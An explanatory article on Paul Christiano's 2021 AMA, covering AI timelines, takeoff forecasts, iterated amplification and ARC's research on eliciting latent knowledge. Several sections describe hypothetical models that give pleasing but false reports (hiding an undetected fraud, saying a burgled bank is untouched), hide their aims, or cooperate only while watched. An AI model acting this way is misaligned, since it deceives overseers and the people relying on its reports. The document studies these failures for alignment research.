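# Paul Christiano's 2021 "Ask Me Anything" on AI alignment

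## The thread, its author and the founding of ARC

In the spring of 2021 the American computer scientist Paul Christiano held an "ask me anything" (AMA) on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for specialists. He worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, and had recently left the AI company OpenAI to start his own research organisation. Readers asked when AI would transform the world, whether anyone could make it safe, and how things would go wrong if nobody did. They also asked about large cardinals, Covid vaccine trials and which city their community should move to (he guessed Seattle).

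The EA Forum's wiki entry *Paul Christiano* dates the post to 28 April. He set aside Friday 30 April and Saturday 1 May to answer questions, and had about 80 when he began. The Alignment Forum's copy of the thread ran to 144 comments. LessWrong's moderators then "curated" the thread, which means they promoted it to the whole readership. The moderator who announced this didn't think the site had ever curated an AMA before and had no settled opinion on whether it should, but liked the number of small insights and half-formed ideas that might otherwise have taken a long time to be published. Christiano said there was a big gap between what he had written up and what he would like to write up, and much of the thread consists of ideas he had not yet written up.

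### Training, generalisation and alignment

A modern AI system is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers automatically. It gives the network an example, scores the output, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI was selling access to in 2021, had been trained this way to predict the next word of text from the internet, rather than to help the person using it. Someone who typed in a question might get back more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another.

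Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to close that gap. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first network towards outputs that the second scores highly. The training target is then human judgement rather than the next word. But people can't always tell whether an output is good or only looks good, so either kind can win the comparison.

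Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which training doesn't test. When someone asked what alignment researchers had learned in the past ten years, Christiano picked out a set of arguments about this problem. According to these arguments, training will probably produce a system that is "trying" to do something, and such a system can perform well in training whatever that something is. Greater knowledge makes this easier, because a system that understands its situation can work out which behaviour scores well. Two networks could therefore score equally well, one because it aims to help and the other because helping scores well for now, and nobody would learn the difference until conditions changed. Christiano added that he didn't think researchers knew much about what was really going on here.

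The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit Christiano had just founded, describes its goal in similar terms. It aims to train models to be helpful and honest, whereas a powerful model that was trying to manipulate and deceive people could do great harm. This goal doesn't specify whose intentions an aligned system should follow. Christiano left that question open deliberately, because he thought researchers should develop the techniques separately from any decision about values, a position he found "surprisingly controversial".

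Much of the thread also assumes some familiarity with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation he co-founded, which had worried about AI catastrophe since long before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, and his long series of essays there, "the sequences", shaped how many of its readers argue. Christiano still used the advice in one of them, *Leave a Line of Retreat*, which tells readers to work out what they would do if an unwelcome belief were true before they judge whether it is, though he found the essay a bit bombastic. He and MIRI had disagreed for years about the prospects for AI. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported Christiano's view that the evidence so far could not justify a confidently pessimistic position. The argument continued after the AMA, and the *Late 2021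 MIRI Conversations* ended with their own question thread, which listed both Christiano and Yudkowsky among the people ready to answer.

### From theory to OpenAI

Christiano's background is in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove what algorithms can and cannot do. He has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, according to his official biography at NIST (2024), the US standards agency. Filan (2021), introducing him on the AXRP podcast, said the doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data. Christiano finished it in 2017 before going to OpenAI. He also spent three to six months teaching himself practical machine learning. He thought theory and machine learning drew on much the same skills, though machine learning involved switching between tasks, while theory involved following one line of reasoning for a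 long time and having some clever idea.

Asked for his main research mistake, Christiano said that between 2012 and 2014 he had dismissed imitation learning (training a system to copy what a person does) and nearly every other approach to alignment based on machine learning. He noticed the problem only when he sat down to write out carefully why he thought those approaches were doomed. He concluded that he had regretted it basically every time he shied away from a solution because it felt like cheating. Often the solution did turn out not to count, but he needed to know exactly why.

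At OpenAI, Christiano led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the 2017 paper that set out the modern form of RLHF, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, which began as a project inside ARC. He later ran the team that worked on aligning language models, including GPT-3. In the thread he named two pieces of work he might be proudest of. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was a series of theoretical ideas that began with "approval-directed agents", AI systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly, and led to iterated amplification, in which a person judges an AI's work with copies of earlier versions of that AI as assistants. His favourite of his own blog posts was the one on approval-directed agents, though he said he hadn't really understood where the difficulties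 were when he wrote it.

One reader asked Christiano to imagine that a century had passed and his research had clearly done harm, and to explain what had happened. Christiano thought it most plausible that he had crowded out people who would have done better, or left the field confused and with sloppy standards. He thought it less plausible that his alignment techniques had hastened dangerous AI, either because nobody could build powerful systems without them or because they made such systems more profitable to build. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that the people who set out to create artificial intelligence had presumably meant well too, so the alignment field should watch for ways it could do harm. Christiano replied that even if he tried full-time to speed AI up, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if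 AI came sooner. Another commenter answered that if alignment researchers understand something important about AI that the rest of the field has missed, a few of them could speed it up far out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano's defence works for an average researcher, but it is doubtful that he was one, since he helped make RLHF practical.

### Leaving OpenAI and founding ARC

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, shortly after a group of its staff had left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Readers asked whether the departures were connected. He wouldn't speak for the others, but said he left mostly because he wanted to do conceptual and theoretical work, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner if the earlier departure of a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, hadn't made him the alignment team's manager.

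The timing was "not a complete coincidence", though. Many of the people he used to talk with at OpenAI had left, so he had less reason to stay and more to gain from talking with people elsewhere. The departures had also shaken up safety work at the company, and he thought this made it an unusually good time to change his own team's management too. He acknowledged that this last reason might be a rationalisation.

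Christiano still told alignment researchers to consider OpenAI, where his former team continued under Jan Leike. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would turn out not to be extremely hard and that people would botch it anyway, under pressure, when it counted. In his view, the best protection against that was a team inside a leading company that had already practised on the strongest available models and earned its colleagues' trust. If alignment did need big new ideas, a similar team would still be needed to test them on real systems and put them to use. He called his enthusiasm for OpenAI tentative because he was no longer as well informed about it, and mentioned DeepMind and Google as other reasonable choices.

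Christiano spent the months after January planning, doing some theory, dealing with logistics and taking time off. On 26 April he announced ARC, which had a staff of one. It would first look for a training method that worked in practice and that AI companies could adopt immediately. A reader wondered whether ARC would stay at three researchers and a few understudies or grow to thirty people, like MIRI. Christiano hoped to hire perhaps two researchers in 2021 and, if things went well, to double the organisation every year or two for a while. He would be surprised if he wanted to stop short of ten. The first recruits were to do his kind of theory. He didn't know what would come after that, and could even imagine becoming disappointed with the theory early enough to make his first hires in another area.

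### Reading the answers

Several participants were researchers with their own positions to defend. Daniel Kokotajlo questioned Christiano on forecasts, especially on how much more computing power it would take to build AI that transforms the economy, which he called his "biggest crux". Joe Collman challenged iterated amplification, doubting that the people inside the process would stick to their task once they could see a better use for the machine intelligence. Neel Nanda asked why so few researchers had written down concretely how AI might lead to catastrophe. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defended their programme, which uses causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to control, after Christiano explained why he was only moderately keen on it. Carey agreed with Christiano on nearly all the facts but drew a more hopeful conclusion.

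Christiano wrote his answers quickly and said so repeatedly. He called one set of probabilities "obviously pretty unreliable and made up on the spot" and asked that some of his remarks on other people's research not be taken too seriously. Some of these caveats reflected real inconsistencies. He gave a quick estimate of how much hardware and software progress still separated AI from human-level intelligence, then noticed that it might imply much earlier dates than he normally believed in, and attributed the mismatch mostly to thoughtlessness. Elsewhere he gave a date for transformative AI and warned that it probably differed from what he had told the last person who asked. He left such conflicts in deliberately, writing "inconsistencies preserved to give a sense for stability".

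His arithmetic could be loose too. Asked whether more researchers should hold AMAs, Christiano guessed that researchers should spend 5 to 10% of their time on public communication, and 1% of that on something like an AMA. He took this to mean one every two years, then perhaps every four. If a year has 250 working days and each AMA takes a day, his percentages give one every four to eight years. This sum is unimportant, but he estimated the probabilities about the end of the world in the same sitting and by the same method, so a gap of ten percentage points between two of them means very little.

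Christiano's reasoning looks steadier than the figures he gave. When a reader asked whether he stood by two long podcast interviews from 2018 and 2019, he guessed that he would now disagree with about 5% of what he had said and feel ambivalent about another 5%. He was judging his own consistency without listening to the interviews again, so his estimate deserves some discount. Still, an argument he had been making for years is better evidence of what he believed in 2021 than a percentage he came up with while answering questions.

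Christiano had only "vaguely" hoped to write something for everyone, and some questions went unanswered. These included whom he admired, which mistaken intuition he thought most common among alignment researchers, and what a 17-year-old should do to become the next Paul Christiano. The most regrettable omission is who his best critic was and what that critic had been right about. He had 80 questions and two days, so there is no reason to read anything into the omissions, but they leave the case against his views to Kokotajlo, Collman and others.

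In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within NIST that tests advanced models. He went back to ARC as executive director in August 2026, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*. A month later the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. He remains a senior adviser at NIST, where he takes no part in any model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI.

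## When transformative AI would arrive, and how fast

A reader asked Christiano for his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. He wasn't sure what "AGI" meant, so he answered for transformative AI (TAI), by which he meant AI that makes the world economy double every four years. His median was 2065, meaning he thought TAI was as likely to come before that year as after it. He spread his probability widely in both directions, with perhaps 25% on TAI by 2040.

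World output has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), far faster than the world economy has ever grown. TAI in this sense is defined by its economic effect, so a brilliant system in a laboratory wouldn't count until it had changed what the world produces.

### Ten orders of magnitude

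Christiano unintentionally gave a rather different date when another reader asked how many ideas researchers still needed for human-level AI. The reader's example was a small change to the arithmetic inside neural networks that had made them easier to train. Christiano thought the answer was more likely than not zero. He thought ideas like that one mostly help researchers get more out of the available hardware, and that the basic method of training a system on tasks that require thought would eventually reach human level.

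He therefore gave an estimate in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM of software progress. His median, which he called "pretty made-up", was that 10 OOMs remained before human-level intelligence, about half from hardware and half from software.

Ten OOMs is a ten-billion-fold improvement, and the arrival date depends on how quickly that improvement happens. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. OpenAI hadn't published a figure for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. That is an increase of about 1.8 OOMs in a little under three years, or 0.65 a year. If software contributed an equal amount, as in Christiano's split, the total would be 1.3 OOMs a year, and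 ten would take less than eight years. Counting from the AMA, human-level intelligence would arrive around the start of 2029.

A median of 2065 implies a much slower rate. Ten OOMs over 44 years is 0.23 a year, or an improvement of only 70% annually from bigger budgets, better chips and better software combined. The fast rate can't last, because much of it comes from companies spending more on each training run, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets by ten. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that he expected scaling to go much faster over the next four or five years than afterwards. But even if the rate is 1.3 OOMs a year for five years and then drops to 0.3, the tenth OOM arrives around 2038. A human-level system would need some time to change the economy, but hardly another 25 years.

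Christiano blamed this mismatch mostly on haste, but he allowed that some of it might reflect real information from estimating in a different way. That possibility deserved more weight than he gave it. Kokotajlo asked whether "hardware" included higher spending or only cheaper chips, which makes a large difference to the rate, but Christiano didn't reply.

### Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude

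Kokotajlo's "biggest crux" was a version of the same problem. He asked how likely it was that 12 more orders of magnitude of computing power (a trillion times as much) would be enough for TAI or something comparable within about five years. Christiano said 70%. He imagined all the world's hardware suddenly running a trillion times faster, and gave a 90% chance that TAI would then be possible in some sense. He gave an 80% chance that developers would manage to build it, since they would have to adapt their algorithms very quickly to a larger jump than anyone had experienced. Multiplying the two gives 72%, close to his overall answer.

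Kokotajlo replied that the 80% didn't belong in the calculation. He was asking how much computing power would have to grow, with ideas held constant, before people could build TAI in a few years. He had imagined a sudden increase in hardware only to pose that question, so trouble coping with the suddenness shouldn't count, and he took Christiano's real answer to be close to 90%. The question came from the forecasting framework of Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, whose median was 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo put the probability that 12 would be enough at about 80%, after talking to sceptics and trying to allow for things nobody had thought of. He said Cotra also found 80% plausible, but was trying to adjust downwards for biases and unknowns.

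Kokotajlo was right about this. Computing power grows over years, and developers adapt as it does, so a forecast of the date should use the 90% figure. But a 90% chance of TAI within 12 OOMs is hard to reconcile with Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance by 2065. If software gains count as extra computing power, even half an OOM a year brings 12 OOMs by 2045, twenty years earlier. Christiano had warned that if his other numbers implied a much lower probability than 90%, readers should distrust both those numbers and the 90%.

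Christiano rejected one of the routes Kokotajlo had in mind, a far larger successor to GPT-3 with various aids built around it. Text contains both signal, which a cleverer reader could predict, and noise, which nobody could. For example, if a character in a story buys a raffle ticket, even the most intelligent reader can't work out its number. Christiano thought GPT-3 was still learning mostly signal, because the prediction error of such models kept falling smoothly as they grew. He expected noise to become a serious problem soon, and guessed from theory that it would be overwhelming for a model nine orders of magnitude bigger, which would also be very expensive to train. He thought such a model might or might not reach a given standard, but that developers would do something smarter instead.

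Kokotajlo didn't think this meant the approach had failed. He agreed that noise would eventually dominate, but he was more interested in the aids: careful prompting, further training by reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results), and copies of the model organised into something like a bureaucracy. He thought people worked somewhat like this, and that this was how they could make long-term plans without many lifetimes of practice.

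Developers kept enlarging the text models and also added the aids. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress that have all kept working so far: pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model works on an answer, and "agent scaffolding" (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Christiano was right that text prediction alone wouldn't be the method, and the additions look much like Kokotajlo's list. By 2023 Christiano was telling Patel that predicting text teaches a weak model a lot but teaches it less and less as it gets stronger. But he didn't think the remedy required new ideas that might take an unknown amount of time to find. He said developers have to make some changes every time they scale something up by five orders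 of magnitude.

### How sudden the growth would be

The speed of the change matters as well as its date, because a gradual rise in growth gives governments and companies years to react. People in the thread called the period of change "takeoff". Christiano counted a takeoff as fast if a one-year doubling of world output starts before a four-year doubling has finished. For example, takeoff is fast if annual growth goes almost directly from 4% to 100%, but gradual if output first grows by 19% a year for four years, which doubles it, and then by 100% in a single year. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 25% chance of a fast takeoff.

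He had recently become more worried about a related possibility, that each doubling of output would come four to eight times faster than the one before, rather than twice as fast. Suppose that one doubling takes 16 years. If each doubling is twice as fast as the last, the next ones take eight years, four, two and one, so people have 14 years of visibly strange growth before the one-year doubling begins. If each is four times as fast, the sequence is 16, four, one, which is on the border of Christiano's definition. If each is eight times as fast, output doubles in two years and then in three months, which is a fast takeoff and would leave governments almost no time to pass laws about it.

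Christiano's reason was that he had begun to take more seriously the idea that if solar panels, robotics and software kept improving without diminishing returns, existing trends would already imply a takeoff faster than the Industrial Revolution. This had little to do with AI, and he said he had no new evidence for it.

### Could it be too late before growth rises?

Kokotajlo had argued in an earlier post that the point of no return, after which people can no longer avert an AI catastrophe, would probably come before the world economy noticeably sped up. If so, people who waited for faster growth before acting would act too late. He listed six ways the point of no return might come first and asked Christiano how likely each was. Christiano answered, but often had to redefine the event first.

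| Kokotajlo's route | Christiano's estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 25% | A one-year doubling of output starts before a four-year doubling finishes |
| AI masters politics or war before it can speed up the economy | 10% | AI lets a small group take over the rest of the world first |
| AI becomes dangerous while it still costs too much for wide use | None | He didn't quite understand how this differed from the politics-or-war route |
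| Many people gain the means to make weapons of mass destruction | 5% | This happens before growth speeds up |
| AI propaganda damages people's judgement | 50% | At some point before growth speeds up, AI makes the beliefs of people who matter worse on balance |
| Leading developers hoard their AI | 5% | They use it too narrowly to speed up growth |

These probabilities shouldn't be added together, because the routes overlap and most of the events don't amount to a point of no return. The 50% for propaganda covers any moment at which AI does more harm than good to people's beliefs, and Christiano said it would be lower if the harm had to be larger or had to hold on average over the whole period. He also gave a 50% chance that, without regulation, weapons technology would at some point allow a very large number of small groups to each destroy the world. He thought most of the 10% for politics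 and war came from cases where a technology could have transformed the economy but people were slow to roll it out. Using the technology to take over the world would require fewer people to adopt it.

He also objected to the idea of a point of no return, because its timing depends on who would be turning back. If nobody intervenes, the outcome may have been inevitable long before AI existed. If a miracle created unprecedented political will, people could probably still turn back when the economy was growing by more than 100% a year. He knew of no reasonable definition under which the point was very likely to come before growth rose significantly.

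Donald Hobson, another commenter, disputed the 5% estimate for hoarding. Christiano had found the scenario hard to imagine because a developer that held its AI back would need an enormous lead over any country that used the same technology to grow. Hobson replied that a smaller lead might be enough if extra money couldn't buy much extra progress. This could happen if the best researchers were too committed to their own projects to switch, or if a few projects already owned most of the new chips and refused to sell. He added that using a technology might show competitors how it works. These conditions are quite specific, but they do weaken the assumption that the fastest-growing economy must win.

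### From 2065 to "within a year"

In 2023 Christiano gave Patel much-quoted odds of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around the sun that would collect most of its energy. He remarked that this was a slightly odd way to put it, since it depends on a civilisation's physical industry as much as on its AI, and he took it to involve growth by a factor of around a billion. He thought human-level AI would have to arrive within three or four years for a Dyson sphere by 2030, which leaves two to three years for industry to grow. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so if industry really had to grow that much in that time, it would have to double about once a month.

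So the 2023 event is far more demanding than a world economy that doubles every four years, and any civilisation would reach TAI before it. If Christiano was being consistent, he must have put at least 40% on TAI by 2040, up from 25% in 2021. He was recalling these numbers from some months earlier, and he thought the 40% probably dated from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. When he made up some component probabilities on the spot during the interview, he noticed that they implied something more like 60% by 2040.

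In his forecast, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a system five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 would be as capable as a person in the ways that matter. If it was, he saw a 50% chance that companies would still have to do a great deal of tedious work, such as gathering data and rearranging jobs, before they could use it in place of people. He also allowed for delays and deliberate slowdowns. Patel asked why he was more cautious than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Christiano replied that nobody had a good trend to extrapolate. Researchers could predict a larger model's error at guessing text, but they couldn't say how that error related to useful intellectual work.

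Researchers have since found a trend of roughly that kind. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks the model can usually complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, or growing six- to eightfold each year. They called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding, but admitted it had flaws.

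In November 2026, Christiano told Patel in a second interview that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He meant AI that was much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the top priority was to learn whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away.

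His main reason, for the very short term, was that AI was taking over more and more of the work of developing AI. If each improvement in AI provides more and better research labour, the next improvement comes sooner, so the 2021 calculation's assumption of a steady number of OOMs each year no longer holds. METR had just estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to three times unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Before the METR report, Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, had put 50% on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards the whole team expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes Christiano's new forecast as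 another reaction to the METR report, and complains that people who had been listening to the AI companies should have changed their minds months before.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster progress at an AI company shows only that AI can speed up AI research. A superhuman AI researcher may still lack data about everything else, and collecting it could take years. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. The objection about data is close to Christiano's own view in 2023 that the work of fitting AI to ordinary jobs might hold up even a very capable system. Informed people still disagree considerably about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo put more than 50% on AI that surpasses any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil,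 another AI researcher, said about 20%, and his median for the full automation of work was 2040.

Christiano's three forecasts are about different events, so they can't be compared directly. The 2021 date was for an economy that doubles every four years, and the 2023 figures were for a civilisation able to build a Dyson sphere. The 2026 forecast is for an AI system, which could exist in a data centre before it had added anything to world output, and it assumes that nobody slows down. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 therefore doesn't imply the same chance of TAI by then. Still, superintelligence that soon would be very hard to reconcile with even odds that TAI arrives after 2065, and Christiano's views have clearly changed a lot.

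Superintelligence in 2027 would also change how his exchange with Kokotajlo reads. Because the economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, superintelligence would come before any four-year doubling of output, and takeoff could be gradual only if output still took years to double after that. Christiano now worries that people could lose control of AI within months, with nothing unusual in the growth figures. Kokotajlo made that argument in 2021, and Christiano doubted it.

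Most of Christiano's 2021 estimates can't be checked yet. The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, so TAI hasn't arrived, as Christiano and nearly everyone else expected, but that growth rate can't yet show whether takeoff will be fast. Progress in AI itself is more informative. Todd compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Christiano's hasty estimate of ten OOMs may turn out to be his best answer on timelines. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, it would have taken eight or nine OOMs, at a rate of 1.3 a year.

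## The plan to find an alignment algorithm that works on paper

A reader asked Christiano which important truth few people around him accepted. He gave about even odds that it was possible to develop an algorithm that really looked, on paper, as if it should align powerful machine learning systems. He called this his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He said they didn't expect such an algorithm but were still excited for him to try.

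The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts an algorithm as working on paper only if its researchers can't tell a plausible story in which it fails. This lets them get through many ideas quickly without programming any of them, but they accept that they may reject some good methods. For example, ARC would reject a method that fails only on a network that hides its aims, even though ordinary training might never produce such a network.

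Another reader asked how many more ideas people needed before they could reliably build human-level AI without causing something as bad as extinction. The reader was counting ideas about as big as the suggestion that AI could learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what people want from how they act. Christiano's median was between 10 and 20. He also put significant probability on very high numbers and on zero, which would mean researchers already had every big idea they needed.

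Christiano hoped that the training method ARC was looking for would also better prepare companies for later systems. Once he had it, he would publish it, talk to people at the companies and help them put it into practice. He also wanted to advise people who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously on what to ask for. If companies were slow to adopt the method, alignment researchers would at least have a proposal they all felt good about.

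### Iterated amplification and its limits

Christiano would have skipped inverse reinforcement learning. He thought developers might as well ask people whether an AI's output was good, and put their effort into helping those people give better answers. Iterated amplification is one way to help them.

Suppose an AI has written a 300-page plan for a power station and a person has to judge it. The person hands parts of the job to copies of the current model. One copy checks the costs, another checks the cooling system, and a third looks for contradictions between them. Together they judge the plan better than the person could alone. Developers then train a new model on these judgements until it can do by itself roughly what the whole group did, and copies of the new model become the assistants for the next round. The developers hope that the group always stays more capable than the model being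 trained, and that each aligned model helps to produce another. By the last rounds, the assistants do nearly all the judging.

This works only if the group can find out what the model in training knows, a requirement Christiano called "epistemic competitiveness". It was his favourite important idea that hadn't yet been written up, though he admitted this was largely because it was central to his own thinking. A network trained on millions of medical scans, for example, might detect a disease from a faint pattern that no doctor has described. A doctor could divide the diagnosis into a hundred smaller questions for a hundred assistants and still miss the pattern, because none of the questions would be about it. The model would then know more than its overseers, and they couldn't tell whether it was using that knowledge well.

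Christiano thought one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers was how much of this "alien" knowledge AI systems will have. He had noticed that more experimentally minded people tended to be more optimistic about it. He also said that his work at ARC grew out of getting a clear picture of amplification's limits.

### Low stakes and pleasing answers

Christiano started with cases in which no single decision is disastrous. If an AI recommends a bad supplier, the company loses some money, notices the mistake and trains the model to avoid it, but if an AI controls a weapon, the company may not get a chance to correct a mistake. Restricting the problem to low stakes let him set aside rare, catastrophic failures and ask whether people could judge a model's ordinary work. When someone asked whether researchers had solved any part of alignment, he said he didn't think so. He said the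 closest was the case of low-stakes decisions by AI that is weak compared with people, "though even then not quite".

Christiano left the high-stakes problem to others but thought it needed more theorists. In this problem, developers have a test that accepts or rejects a model's output for a given input, and they want a model that passes on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in training. Proving that a large network does this is very hard, and the test may itself be a neural network that could be wrong. Many researchers were sceptical of the whole approach for that reason. Christiano found their scepticism reasonable but still wanted theorists to find out which methods were dead ends.

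Low stakes don't help when people can't recognise the harm. In recent months Christiano had come to think that "tell me what I want to hear" models made up a larger share than he had imagined of the generalisation problems that bigger models and more varied data won't fix.

For example, suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about its accounts, and auditors score the answers. The model might learn to report what is in the accounts, or it might learn to report what the auditors would conclude. On every invoice that the auditors understand, these two models give the same answer and get the same score, so training on more of those invoices would not separate them. If the auditors miss a fraud, the model that agrees with them scores higher, so training favours it. When someone later commits a fraud too intricate for any auditor to detect, that model tells the company that nothing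 is wrong.

### Would the person stick to the task?

Iterated amplification also depends on the person at its centre answering the question they are given, and Joe Collman doubted that anyone would. Everyone cares about some things more than the question in front of them, and the more resources they have, the more they give up by answering it. Someone asked to check a spreadsheet with the help of a million capable assistants might decide that the world needed a vaccine more, and send back instructions for making one. Collman thought anyone would do something like this given enough resources. He was especially confident that rational and altruistic people would, and those are the people developers would want in the role.

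The model would have the same problem, because to predict a person's answers well it has to account for their boredom, effort and other priorities, including the point at which they would give up on the question. Collman expected this to produce mostly useful information that nobody had asked for, but he couldn't rule out deception for people's own good. Developers might want the model to behave differently from the person in such cases, but then they would need some other reason to trust it.

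Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. The "human" in his scheme was a monitored process, like the one companies already used to label data, in which contractors and developers discuss the labels and go over their disagreements. The process would also keep collecting human judgements on the questions that mattered. Collman's scenario would therefore require the examples on real contractors' screens to contain something like bribes or threats. Developers could flag any model that produced such examples and coach the contractors. The contractors would make few decisions about values anyway, because their job was to help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence. Christiano was more concerned that an AI's highly optimised output could push people into behaving badly, but he thought their motives were only a small part of that problem.

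Collman accepted that he had been picturing an isolated person, but still thought there was a significant issue. He was more concerned about persuasion than extortion, since a contractor might sincerely come to believe that a direct answer was a waste. A contractor who would rather send something more useful, but answers directly to avoid being removed from the project, cooperates only because someone is watching. A model trained on that contractor's work might learn the same conditional cooperation. Collman added that anyone free to type whatever they like makes a value judgement with every reply. He planned to state his concern more precisely, and acknowledged that it might disappear when he did.

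Monitoring is a good way to deal with contractors who slack off, but it can't show why the diligent ones are diligent. Still, Collman's argument also assumes that a model would infer a hidden motive from thousands of direct answers and then act on it when conditions changed. A model that kept answering directly would fit the same data, and nobody could say in 2021 which a network would learn.

### From latent knowledge to explanations

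ARC's first big report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), dealt with a similar ambiguity. It was about how to get a model to report what it has learned about the world when its ordinary outputs don't reveal it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage of an undisturbed bank, even though its internal calculations represent the burglary. Its developers could also train it to answer questions, but if they judge the answers from the footage, they will reward it for saying that nothing is wrong. The essay's author thought the problem made philosophical sense but struggled to think of an experiment on existing models that would test it.

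An honest model and one that merely gives pleasing answers can behave identically in training, so ARC began studying how a network produces its outputs. ARC later described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the algorithms inside a trained network, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. ARC's first empirical paper, published in 2024, was about estimating the probability of very rare outputs from language models.

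Rare outputs matter because testing is bad at finding them. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong. An explanation of how the model works might reveal the danger even if no test triggers it.

ARC expects such explanations because of the "no-coincidence principle", which Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to this principle, if a calculation gives a very surprising result, there should be a reason that people can find. For example, if a programmer expected a search method to solve 1% of some puzzles and it solved 99%, mathematicians would assume that the programmer had overlooked some structure in the puzzles or the method. According to *Returning to ARC*, someone has eventually found that structure in essentially every such case.

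### Beating random sampling

Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around a more exact claim, the "matching sampling principle". Running a network on random inputs and averaging the results gives an estimate of its average output. The principle is that for any type of network, some method can do at least as well from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) without relying on such runs, on average over networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by one of ARC's researchers, sets out the agenda. Its rule for what counts is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

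The researcher called one result a "crown jewel" of this approach. It is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, in which each layer of simple units passes numbers to the next. The algorithm estimates the network's average output, to within a chosen error, when the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and it needs less computation than sampling.

A single unit shows why this is possible. Suppose the unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and its input comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One line of algebra gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so estimating the average from n random trials gives a typical error of 0.58/√n. Reducing that error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 trials, and reducing it by another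 factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's algorithm therefore describes the numbers at each layer by their cumulants, a series that begins with the mean, the variance and a measure of lopsidedness. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Keeping more cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate, and for most random weights the estimate is more accurate than sampling would give with the same computation.

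Training, however, makes a network's weights far from random, and the plan is only valuable if it can handle that. ARC wants to detect structure as training adds it and feed it to the estimator as "advice". The estimator could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers could train the model to lower it. ARC has to watch the training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless.

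By June 2026 ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and the researcher wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent little time on inputs from the real world, such as the questions people put to a chatbot. The part closest to the bank camera, a tool to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, was even less developed, and the researcher couldn't begin to explain how it would work.

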